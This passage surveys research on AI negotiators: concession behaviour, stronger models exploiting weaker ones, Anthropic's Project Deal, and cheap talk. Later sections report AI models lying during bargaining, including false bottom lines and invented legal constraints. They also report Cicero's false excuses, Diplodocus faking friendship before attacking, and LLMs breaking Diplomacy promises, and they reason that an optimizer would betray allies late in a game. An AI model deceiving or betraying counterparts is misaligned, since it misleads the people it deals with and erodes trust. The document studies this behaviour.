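Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller did worse, but that could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount and the seller again gained nothing.

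The agents understood the lists. By the middle of the talks, buyers who had a list were right in more than 70% of what they wrote about the seller's priorities in their private reasoning. This partly measures reading comprehension, since the answers were in the prompt, but agents without a list also did better than chance.

The agents mostly conceded without asking for something in return. The researchers measured whether each new offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted and whether it also moved towards the agent's own top priorities, as a traded concession would. When Qwen3-235B conceded, its offers on average moved no closer to its own priorities or moved further away from them. This measure would miss a trade in which the other side makes its concession in the next message, but the final contracts also suggest that agents got little in return. When the two sides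 wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000.

The final price seems to have come from the opening offer. In 123 sedan sales, it closely followed the first price anyone mentioned and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The agents chose their own openings, so this doesn't prove that the openings caused the outcome. But if the agents had been trading well across issues, a buyer who cared little about price should have paid more in exchange for better terms on other issues.

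The researchers then required both agents to fill in a template before each offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for in return. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the proposals didn't fit together. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered with a different exchange, offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Among agents that had the lists, the template raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and brought the contracts no closer to the best ones available.

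These prompts also told the agents that making a deal was important and that they shouldn't reject a good deal because it wasn't perfect, which may explain some of the yielding. It can't explain all of it, because the prompts that came with the lists also warned the agents never to give up something the other side valued without getting something in return.

### Conceding proposals against aggressive ones

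*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* uses a trading game to compare a conceding style with an aggressive one. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. A player who values blue at $0.20 can gain by selling to one who values it at $0.90. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in all, such as six red chips for eight green ones. If both of the other players accept, the game randomly picks one of them to make the trade.

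Qian and colleagues had 216 people play, then ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program from the same starting positions. The program lists the values that the other players might have and crosses off those that don't fit what the players have accepted or refused. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, based on the size of the gain and the chance that somebody accepts. It is close to a strong optimizer for each single move, but it doesn't plan ahead.

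The table shows results for the three-colour version. The gains are what the proposer would get from the trade, measured by its own valuations.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Average gain in accepted proposals | Average gain in rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 |

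GPT-4o matched people in total surplus while asking for much less. In its accepted proposals, it offered about 1.8 chips for each chip it requested, compared with about one for people and slightly less than one for the Bayesian programs. In the two-colour version, Gemini 1.5 Pro made offers that a strong optimizer would never knowingly make. It lost an average of $0.31 on its own accepted proposals, even though its instructions told it not to propose trades that lost money.

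Qian and colleagues had each kind of player negotiate only with its own kind, so the conceding style did little to reduce the group totals. Whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away went to another copy. GPT-4o would probably have given away more than it got back against a Bayesian program.

The Bayesian programs show that negotiators can make aggressive proposals and still achieve a large joint surplus. Their proposals were often refused, but the trades that succeeded were valuable enough to make up for it. However, each program assumes that the others will accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off, and its opponents were copies that followed this rule. People sometimes refuse a small gain when the other side is making a large one, so the 80% doesn't show how well the program would do against people.

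Both language models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tested two newer small models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which behaved differently. About 90% of their proposals swapped one chip for one chip, with almost no gain for the proposer, and they created less surplus than people did. They rarely proposed trades that were very profitable or made a loss.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

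An agent's willingness to concede also depends partly on its manner, which companies that use AI negotiators have to choose. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. In February 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition to find out which instructions work best. The 278 participants wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other in a round robin. The final round had one case about the price of a chair and two multi-issue cases, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences between agents came from the prompts.

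Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt can score high on both. They then related these ratings to the outcomes of 180,098 negotiations.

Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones and created more joint value because they reached agreement more often. When only completed deals were counted, warm agents earned fewer points in the multi-issue cases, and their advantage in creating value was no longer statistically clear. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but more of their talks ended without one.

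A warm agent can earn more overall by closing more deals, even if it gets less from each one. In the multi-issue cases, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got a fallback of 500 if the talks failed. Suppose a warm agent averages 2,000 points per deal and closes 95% of its negotiations, while a less warm agent averages 2,200 but closes 80%. Including the fallback points, the warm agent averages 1,925 points per negotiation and the other averages 1,860. If the fallback were high enough, the less warm agent would earn more, so the value of being agreeable depends partly on the fallback.

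*PieArena* also suggests that being well liked doesn't lead to better terms. When its models negotiated with each other, a model whose reputation score was 0.1 higher than its opponent's took about 2.3 percentage points less of the surplus.

The competition's results are correlations. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, and warmth may do well only when many of the other agents are warm. Warmth is also different from conceding. Warm agents asked more questions, which could uncover trades as well as keep the other side talking. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue cases was instructed to prepare by ranking its own goals and estimating the other side's priorities before it negotiated. It ranked in the top 1% for joint value and received the second-highest satisfaction ratings from its counterparts.

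In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves.

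## Exploitation of weaker negotiators by stronger ones

An agent exploits its counterpart only when the counterpart's mistakes increase the agent's share. The amount exploited is the part of that share that a cleverer counterpart could have kept. Ada often got more than half of the pot without any mistake by Ben, because she had an outside offer, was more patient or moved first. In those cases, a cleverer Ben would have done no better.

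### Swapping the models

Researchers can measure that part by keeping the roles and payoffs fixed and changing only the model in Ben's role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* did this with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini in its supply-contract game. Every pairing played 240 negotiations with the same mix of demand levels, discount factors and first movers, and neither side had an outside option. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

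| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got 37.9% when it bought from a copy of itself and 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Since the payoffs were the same, the extra 14.4 points came from facing a weaker seller. A seller could have done better than GPT-5-mini did, because GPT-5.2 did so against the same buyer.

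GPT-5-mini was much harder to exploit as a buyer. GPT-5.2 took only 2.7 points more from it than from another copy of GPT-5.2, a gap that could be due to chance. Patience mattered more than replacing either the buyer or the seller with GPT-5-mini. In these pairings, buyers got about 67% when they were more patient than the seller and 26% when they were less patient.

The same study also paired the top models of three companies. The next table again gives the buyer's share.

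| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got more from every seller than the other two models did, but as a seller it kept less than they did against every buyer. Its strength as a negotiator therefore depends on its role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest in mixed pairings, where it averaged 66.7% as a buyer. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's own average as a buyer does not, because it faced that seller only in self-play.

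The models' reasoning suggests that the Qwen3-Max sellers went wrong because they tended to add a markup to their costs, which ignores how much the buyer would pay. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers would have given it between 82% and 92% of the surplus.

A swap shows that a better result was possible, but not that the loser had enough information to find it. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* instead compares the models' play with a calculated equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games, and finds that language models concede too much and give way to anchors and pressure.

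### More capable models create more and take more

Several studies have tested whether more capable models generally get better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models negotiate the prices of consumer goods. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers, and the choice of seller model affected the price more than the choice of buyer model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a summary of this work, reports that weaker sellers lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equals. Ríos and colleagues likewise found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro took more from weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini.

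In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a stronger agent can also raise the total payoff. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, ranked by rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which shared projects to fund and who should pay for them.

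Exploitation is measured by comparing what an agent got with a fair payoff. The fair payoff is based on the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties, and on Lindahl cost sharing for shared projects. Under Lindahl cost sharing, agents pay roughly in proportion to how much they benefit. If a project costs 90 and is worth 80 to one agent and 40 to another, the first pays 60 and the second pays 30.

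This measure is looser than the swap test because the Nash solution doesn't account for who moves first or who can wait longer. An agent could therefore get more than its fair payoff even if the other side made no mistakes. But those advantages would explain why the excess grows with capability only if the more capable models also had the better positions.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capable models raised the joint surplus and also took more from weaker ones. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models, so two advanced agents can still be badly matched. When competition was high, more capability didn't always bring a higher payoff.

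Gaps in capability had a more stable effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. This may be because a treaty term applies to everyone who signs, so a stronger agent that finds a better term may also help the weaker one, whereas an item goes to only one agent. The result is not settled, because an earlier version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a Princeton thesis from April 2026, found the clearest signs of exploitation in item allocation and "diplomatic accords", which appears to be the treaty game under another name.

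Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably improve their results. This fits the finding in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents can work out what the other side wants and still fail to use that knowledge. Extra reasoning may improve an agent's understanding of the negotiation without improving its offers. GPT-5.2's share of the surplus also stayed about the same when it reasoned more. But both sides in that test seem to have been GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting, so any advantage would have cancelled out.

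*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison with newer models. It ranked twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by the chips they won in 50 newly generated card games similar to poker. For four model families, it also compared high and low reasoning effort on identical deals against the same opponents. Models in every family won more chips with high effort, but the gain was statistically clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it depended on three games.

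Ten models also negotiated contracts with four issues and private values. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats so that neither model benefited from a better position. Strategic skill, measured by a model's rank in the card games, correlated more strongly with the model's own earnings (a rank correlation of 0.82) than with the joint value of its deals (0.54).

The negotiation results come from only 36 of these double games. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 earned clearly more than the rest, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 earned clearly less, and the other six earned nearly equal amounts. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did when selling to o3.

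### Project Deal

All of these experiments used invented payoffs, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade things that people owned. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Anthropic gave each of them a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

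Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

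Random assignment makes this a good test of exploitation. The same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, with the same belongings, price limits and instructions. Anthropic's main estimates were:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
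| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so these differences amount to about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, the difference was $3.64.

Some of the gap came from the opening price. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

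Opus sellers received an average price of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The two averages cover different items, so the $5.55 difference can't all be attributed to exploitation. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid only $2.45 more than Opus buyers. Anthropic acknowledges that even this figure may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

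The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The same proportion in a larger sample might have been significant.

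Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference shrank to about $1 once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, which could easily be due to chance.

Instructions may still matter despite these results. Participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways. Prompts made a large difference in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, but its entrants were writing prompts to win, while Project Deal's participants chatted for less than ten minutes. Anthropic also notes that its finding conflicts somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts affected their agents' performance.

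The participants were colleagues who volunteered, most of the goods were cheap, and the market wasn't especially competitive. The experiment compared only two models, both from the same company. It provides good evidence that Opus 4.5 got better prices than Haiku 4.5 in this market, but the size of the advantage could be very different when companies negotiate large contracts.

### Whether a larger total makes up for a smaller share

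A weaker negotiator may still benefit from facing a stronger one if the stronger one finds a much better deal for both. Suppose two weak agents would create a surplus of 100 and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them and takes 60% of whatever the new pair creates, the remaining weak agent is better off when the new surplus exceeds 125, because its 40% share is then worth more than 50.

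| | Total surplus | Weaker side's share | Weaker side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak agents | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Stronger agent finds a large improvement | 140 | 40% | 56 |
| Stronger agent finds a small improvement | 110 | 40% | 44 |

The weaker side gets the same share in both cases, but it gains 6 in one and loses 6 in the other. If its share falls from 50% to 40%, it gains only if the total grows by more than 25%. If its share falls to 30%, the total has to grow by more than 67%.

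As a seller, GPT-5-mini kept 58.1% of the surplus against a copy of itself but only 47.7% against GPT-5.2. The total surplus would have had to grow by 22% to make up for the smaller share. But pairs of identical models already captured 96.1% of the possible surplus on average, and the mixed pairs captured 96.8%, so almost all of GPT-5.2's gain came out of GPT-5-mini's share.

A larger surplus can more plausibly make up for a weak negotiator's smaller share when two weak negotiators would miss much of the surplus on their own. In *PieArena*'s consulting case, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash found 75% of the possible surplus and two copies of GPT-5 found 96%. If Flash and GPT-5 also found 96% together, Flash would need more than 39% of that total to do better than it would with half of the 75%. The pair might not reach 96%, since a stronger agent can't always find the best deal if the weaker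 one doesn't understand it.

The answer also depends on what the weaker side would have had otherwise. The folding bike's owner may have been better off selling for $38 through Haiku than not selling, but got $27 less than with Opus. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* concludes that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. The person who upgrades usually benefits, but the other side may gain or lose.

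### How far a strong agent can make others yield

In these experiments, stronger agents made weaker ones yield more but didn't make them capitulate. GPT-5-mini still kept nearly half of the surplus when selling to GPT-5.2, and all 480 negotiations between the two models ended in agreement. The argument that a strong optimizer never concedes assumes that it can make the other side yield, and these results only partly support that assumption. Stronger agents also made concessions themselves. In one all-Opus market, the agent selling a folding bike asked for about $75 and settled for $65.

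A negotiator can't gain more from exploitation than the other side's mistakes are worth. Shadarevian and colleagues show this most clearly in their card games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. They calculated the equilibrium strategy, which makes no mistakes, for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. No model came out ahead, including GPT-6 Astra, which plays these games almost perfectly.

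In a two-player zero-sum card game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Bargaining offers no such guarantee, because a perfectly rational seller can still end up with nothing if the buyer refuses every reasonable price.

To exploit a weaker counterpart, a strong agent has to identify its mistakes. Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies as computer programs, then had models play against those programs. Some players received a full description of the program's strategy and others did not. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best reply, they scored play from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best.

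| Model | Knows the opponent's strategy | Doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models exploited their opponent almost perfectly when they knew how it would play, and much less well when they had to guess. (Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.) Llama did no better with the information than without it. Each match was a single deal, which gave the models little chance to learn from the opponent's moves, so they might do better over a long negotiation. Still, a weaker negotiator can protect itself somewhat by hiding its strategy and limits.

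## Bluffing and broken promises, in haggling and in Diplomacy

A seller who would accept 60 but claims to need at least 90 is bluffing, while one who keeps quiet about the limit has said nothing false. If the buyer believes the bluff, the seller gets a better price without conceding anything. A promise can work the same way, because the negotiator who makes it gains something now and gives up nothing until it falls due.

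A bluff is about the bluffer's own position, while a lie about facts is about anything else, such as whether the bicycle has new brakes. A seller who knows that the frame is cracked and doesn't mention it withholds a fact. A seller who agrees to keep the bicycle until Friday and sells it to someone else on Thursday breaks a promise but may not have lied, because they may have meant to keep the promise and changed their mind when a better offer came. Researchers can find a broken promise only by comparing what someone said with what they did later, and even that doesn't show whether the speaker was sincere.

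### When costless talk carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and commits nobody to anything. Suppose half of all bicycle sellers have a limit of 60 and the other half have a limit of 90. If buyers believed the claim "my limit is 90" and paid more because of it, both kinds of seller would make it. Buyers would then learn nothing from the claim and would still think the two limits equally likely.

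This changes if the claim can lose the seller a sale. Suppose buyers believe the seller's stated limit, and either agree to a price halfway between it and their own limit or leave if their own limit is lower. A seller whose true limit is 60 can claim 90, and will gain 35 from a buyer with a limit of 100 but nothing from a buyer with a limit of 80. Admitting to 60 would gain the seller 20 from the first buyer and 10 from the second. The bluff is better only if more than 40% of buyers have the higher limit. If fewer do, the seller gains more by telling the truth, and buyers can then trust a claim of 90, because only sellers who need 90 make it.

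In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a speaker can credibly reveal when the two sides' interests only partly overlap. Suppose a repair takes between 0 and 10 hours, with every length equally likely, and only the mechanic knows how long it will take. The customer wants to pay for exactly the hours needed, and the mechanic would like to bill one hour more. If the customer believed any exact figure the mechanic gave, the mechanic would always add an hour.

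The customer can still believe a rough statement. Suppose "small job" means less than 3 hours and "big job" means more, and the customer orders the average for each range, 1.5 or 6.5 hours. A mechanic with a 2-hour job would like to bill 3 hours, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, and so calls the job small. A mechanic with a 4-hour job would like to bill 5, which is closer to 6.5, and so calls the job big. The dividing line is at 3 hours because a mechanic with a 3-hour job would like to bill 4, which is equally far from both orders.

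As the mechanic's interests diverge from the customer's, the range of "small" jobs shrinks. If the mechanic wants at least 2.5 extra hours, no message is believable. Haggling over a price is close to this extreme, since the two sides agree on little except wanting a sale.

Reputation gives a negotiator another reason to be honest. Suppose a dealer gains 10 by bluffing a regular customer, who has a 50% chance of finding out. The customer's trust is worth 3 to the dealer on every later deal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per deal, that trust is worth 3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 27, so the expected loss from bluffing is 13.5, more than the gain. With a discount factor of 0.8, the trust is worth only 12, the expected loss falls to 6, and the dealer does better to bluff. On the last deal, the dealer has no future trust to lose. A strong optimizer's honesty can therefore depend on how long it expects the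 relationship to last.

### Lie rates in business-school cases

The models in *PieArena* had little reputation to protect, because each negotiation was separate. Zhu and colleagues had another language model read both sides' private instructions and the transcript, then list every lie with a quotation and a reason. That model counted invented facts or authority used as leverage, false claims about the speaker's own limits or alternatives, and false claims about the rules of the case. It didn't count opinions, arithmetic mistakes, silence, or vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

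In a negotiation over a contractor's quote for tree work, o4-mini played a homeowner who could spend up to $17,000 but said of an offer of about $9,500, "That's truly my max." Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the contractor, called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line", although it would have done the job for $7,000. Both statements were bluffs. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter in another case, lied about a fact when it said the company's lawyers prohibited a job rotation that its instructions allowed.

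The table gives the number of lies per 100 messages when the models negotiated with each other without planning aids.

| Model | All cases | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 5.8 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 29.7 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 19.7 | 46.8 | 6.4 |
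| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 | 39.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro lied more when only the price was at stake. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because most persuasion about a price relies on claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

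Lying was associated with a slightly larger share of the surplus. In 3,270 deals over several issues, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. No two models differ by a full lie per message, and even the difference in lying between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 3 mini implies an advantage of only about 1.4 points.

With the planning aids, GPT-5's lie rate in price haggling fell from 28.9 to 12.9, but its share of the surplus fell only from 63% to 60%. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 37.6 to 62.1, and its share fell from 52% to 46%. GPT-5 therefore didn't depend on lying, though this doesn't prove that lying was useless, because the aids changed more than honesty.

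The rates also include some doubtful cases. The judge flagged a recruiter for saying a job in New Haven was "non-negotiable", because the instructions allowed other cities. That could be a firm demand rather than a false statement about the rules. It also flagged Grok 4 for saying a salary was $21,000 below the market midpoint when the true gap was about $6,000, which could be a mistake. The judge treated anything missing from the instructions as invented, so it could count a model as lying for adding details to make its role more realistic.

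### What messages do to play between small models

If cheap talk is often uninformative, we might expect two agents to play the same way with or without it. In September 2026, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, using small open-weight versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 (7 to 9 billion parameters each). Two copies of the same model chose between actions A and B for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 matches, each player first sent the other a single non-binding sentence.

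The researchers used four games with different payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If only one chooses B, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, B gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player who plans to choose B has a reason to announce A. In the Stag Hunt, both players get 5 if both choose A, and a player who chooses B against A gets only 3. A player who believes an announcement of A should therefore choose A too.

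Messages reduced how often players changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. With messages, both players also chose A more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and each earned 0.4 to 1.0 more per round.

Much of this gain came from players switching actions less often. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen players switched after every round, even in a game called Harmony, where A is always the better choice. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon, which had alternated less to begin with.

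The effect on joint play was also about the same size in all four games, although theory gives players more reason to believe each other in some than in others. This suggests the messages didn't work only by revealing intentions. But their content mattered to some extent. When Lorè and colleagues removed an internal signal that distinguished cooperative messages from self-interested ones, Qwen and Falcon switched more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These models are far weaker than current frontier models, which may use messages differently.

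### Why Diplomacy players need promises and break them

Talk matters much more in the board game Diplomacy, because players can make little progress without each other's help. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and each power starts with three or four. A power can keep one army or fleet for every centre it holds. The first player to hold 18 wins, or the surviving players can agree to a draw.

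Each turn, the players first talk in private, and can tell each of the other six something different. Then they all write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. The rules don't require players to keep their promises, and players must give their own orders before they can see whether an ally has kept a promise.

All units are equally strong, so a single attacker can't dislodge a single defender. Suppose Italy has an army in Venice and wants Trieste, where Austria has a fleet. Italy's attack fails alone, but if a Turkish army in Serbia supports it, the attack is two against one and succeeds. The Turkish army has then used its turn to win a centre for Italy, so Turkey will want something in return, such as Italian support for an attack on Budapest the next season.

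Both sides gain from this exchange, as A and B did when they traded the delivery date for the price. But Italy gets Trieste before it has to help with Budapest, so it can then refuse to help, or even attack the Turkish army in Serbia.

Italy usually shouldn't betray Turkey early in the game, because it would gain a centre or two but lose a partner it needs for many more turns, and the other players would have reason to distrust it. Betrayal can make more sense later. If Italy and Turkey conquer the whole map and divide it equally, they have 17 centres each, and either can win by taking one more from the other. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw between two players 50 and a defeat nothing. A player who is certain of the draw should then attack if the chance of success is above 50%. A strong optimizer that wants to win would therefore help its ally for most of the game and betray it near the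 end.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, about as well as strong human players. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, Cicero used a planning program to choose its moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on human games, to write messages that fit them.

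Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest with the players it talked to. Park and colleagues disputed this in their 2024 survey *AI Deception*. In one example, Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to attack England while offering to protect England.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who was involved in developing Cicero, has since explained how it avoided lying. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, quotes Zijlstra's account. Cicero generated several possible messages that were honest about its plan, and a filter removed any that would hurt its position. When Cicero had decided to attack a player, the filter removed every message, so Cicero sent that player nothing. It also sometimes stopped answering allies who had rejected its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

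After a move an ally disliked, Cicero often began the next talks with an excuse like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often say this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't repeat it to the same player, and allies often kept working with Cicero.

On this account, Cicero's design led it to withhold facts, and its excuses were lies about facts even though its messages about its plans were generally honest. The account also fits some broken promises, because the design tied each message to Cicero's plan at the time, and that plan could change afterwards. It fits the France and England example less well, because the offer of protection apparently contradicted a plan Cicero had already made. Zijlstra helped build the system and isn't a neutral witness, but its builders made it honest for a strategic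 reason, since players are less likely to trust someone they have caught lying.

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication.

Another of Meta's systems from 2022, Diplodocus, bluffed in a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal only through their orders. In one game, it repeatedly ordered its units to support those of Zijlstra, who was playing Austria. These orders had no tactical use and looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

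Diplodocus gave up little by submitting those orders, so they resembled cheap talk. When it played Germany, it gave up much more to signal peace. It built mainly fleets, which did little to protect its border with France but also made it less of a threat to France. Most French players left it alone. A Germany that intended to attack France would have had little reason to build this way, so the fleets were better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise would have been.

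### Broken promises by general-purpose models

Cicero needed special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presented software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so that ordinary language models can play. The model under test always played France. In the main benchmark, Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, controlled the other six powers.

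The researchers tracked the promises of four models from 2025 over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if the orders violated it directly or indirectly, or if France failed to act. The table gives the percentage of promises that each model broke.

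| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi K2 the largest (51.2%), mainly because Kimi K2 more often attacked or interfered after promising not to. Kimi K2 also made more promises to join attacks, which all four models usually broke, but this explains little of the difference. With the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48%.

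Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that limited their freedom. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a precise order. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of orders in the main benchmark, and models had particular trouble with support orders. These errors are probably too rare to explain all the broken promises of support, since models broke at least two-thirds of those promises. Still, the overall rates are a better measure of unreliability than of deliberate betrayal. The judging was also imprecise. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time.

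Some evidence suggests that staying on good terms with allies can lower a player's score. Scores in the benchmark combine how long France survives, how many centres it holds and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest and stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it had a large army, while Kimi K2 came second and was much less popular. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but Kimi K2 may instead have gained more from talking.

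Kimi K2 also sent aggressive messages to weak models but was much more restrained against stronger ones. A strong optimizer might do the same, since threats work better against players who can't retaliate.

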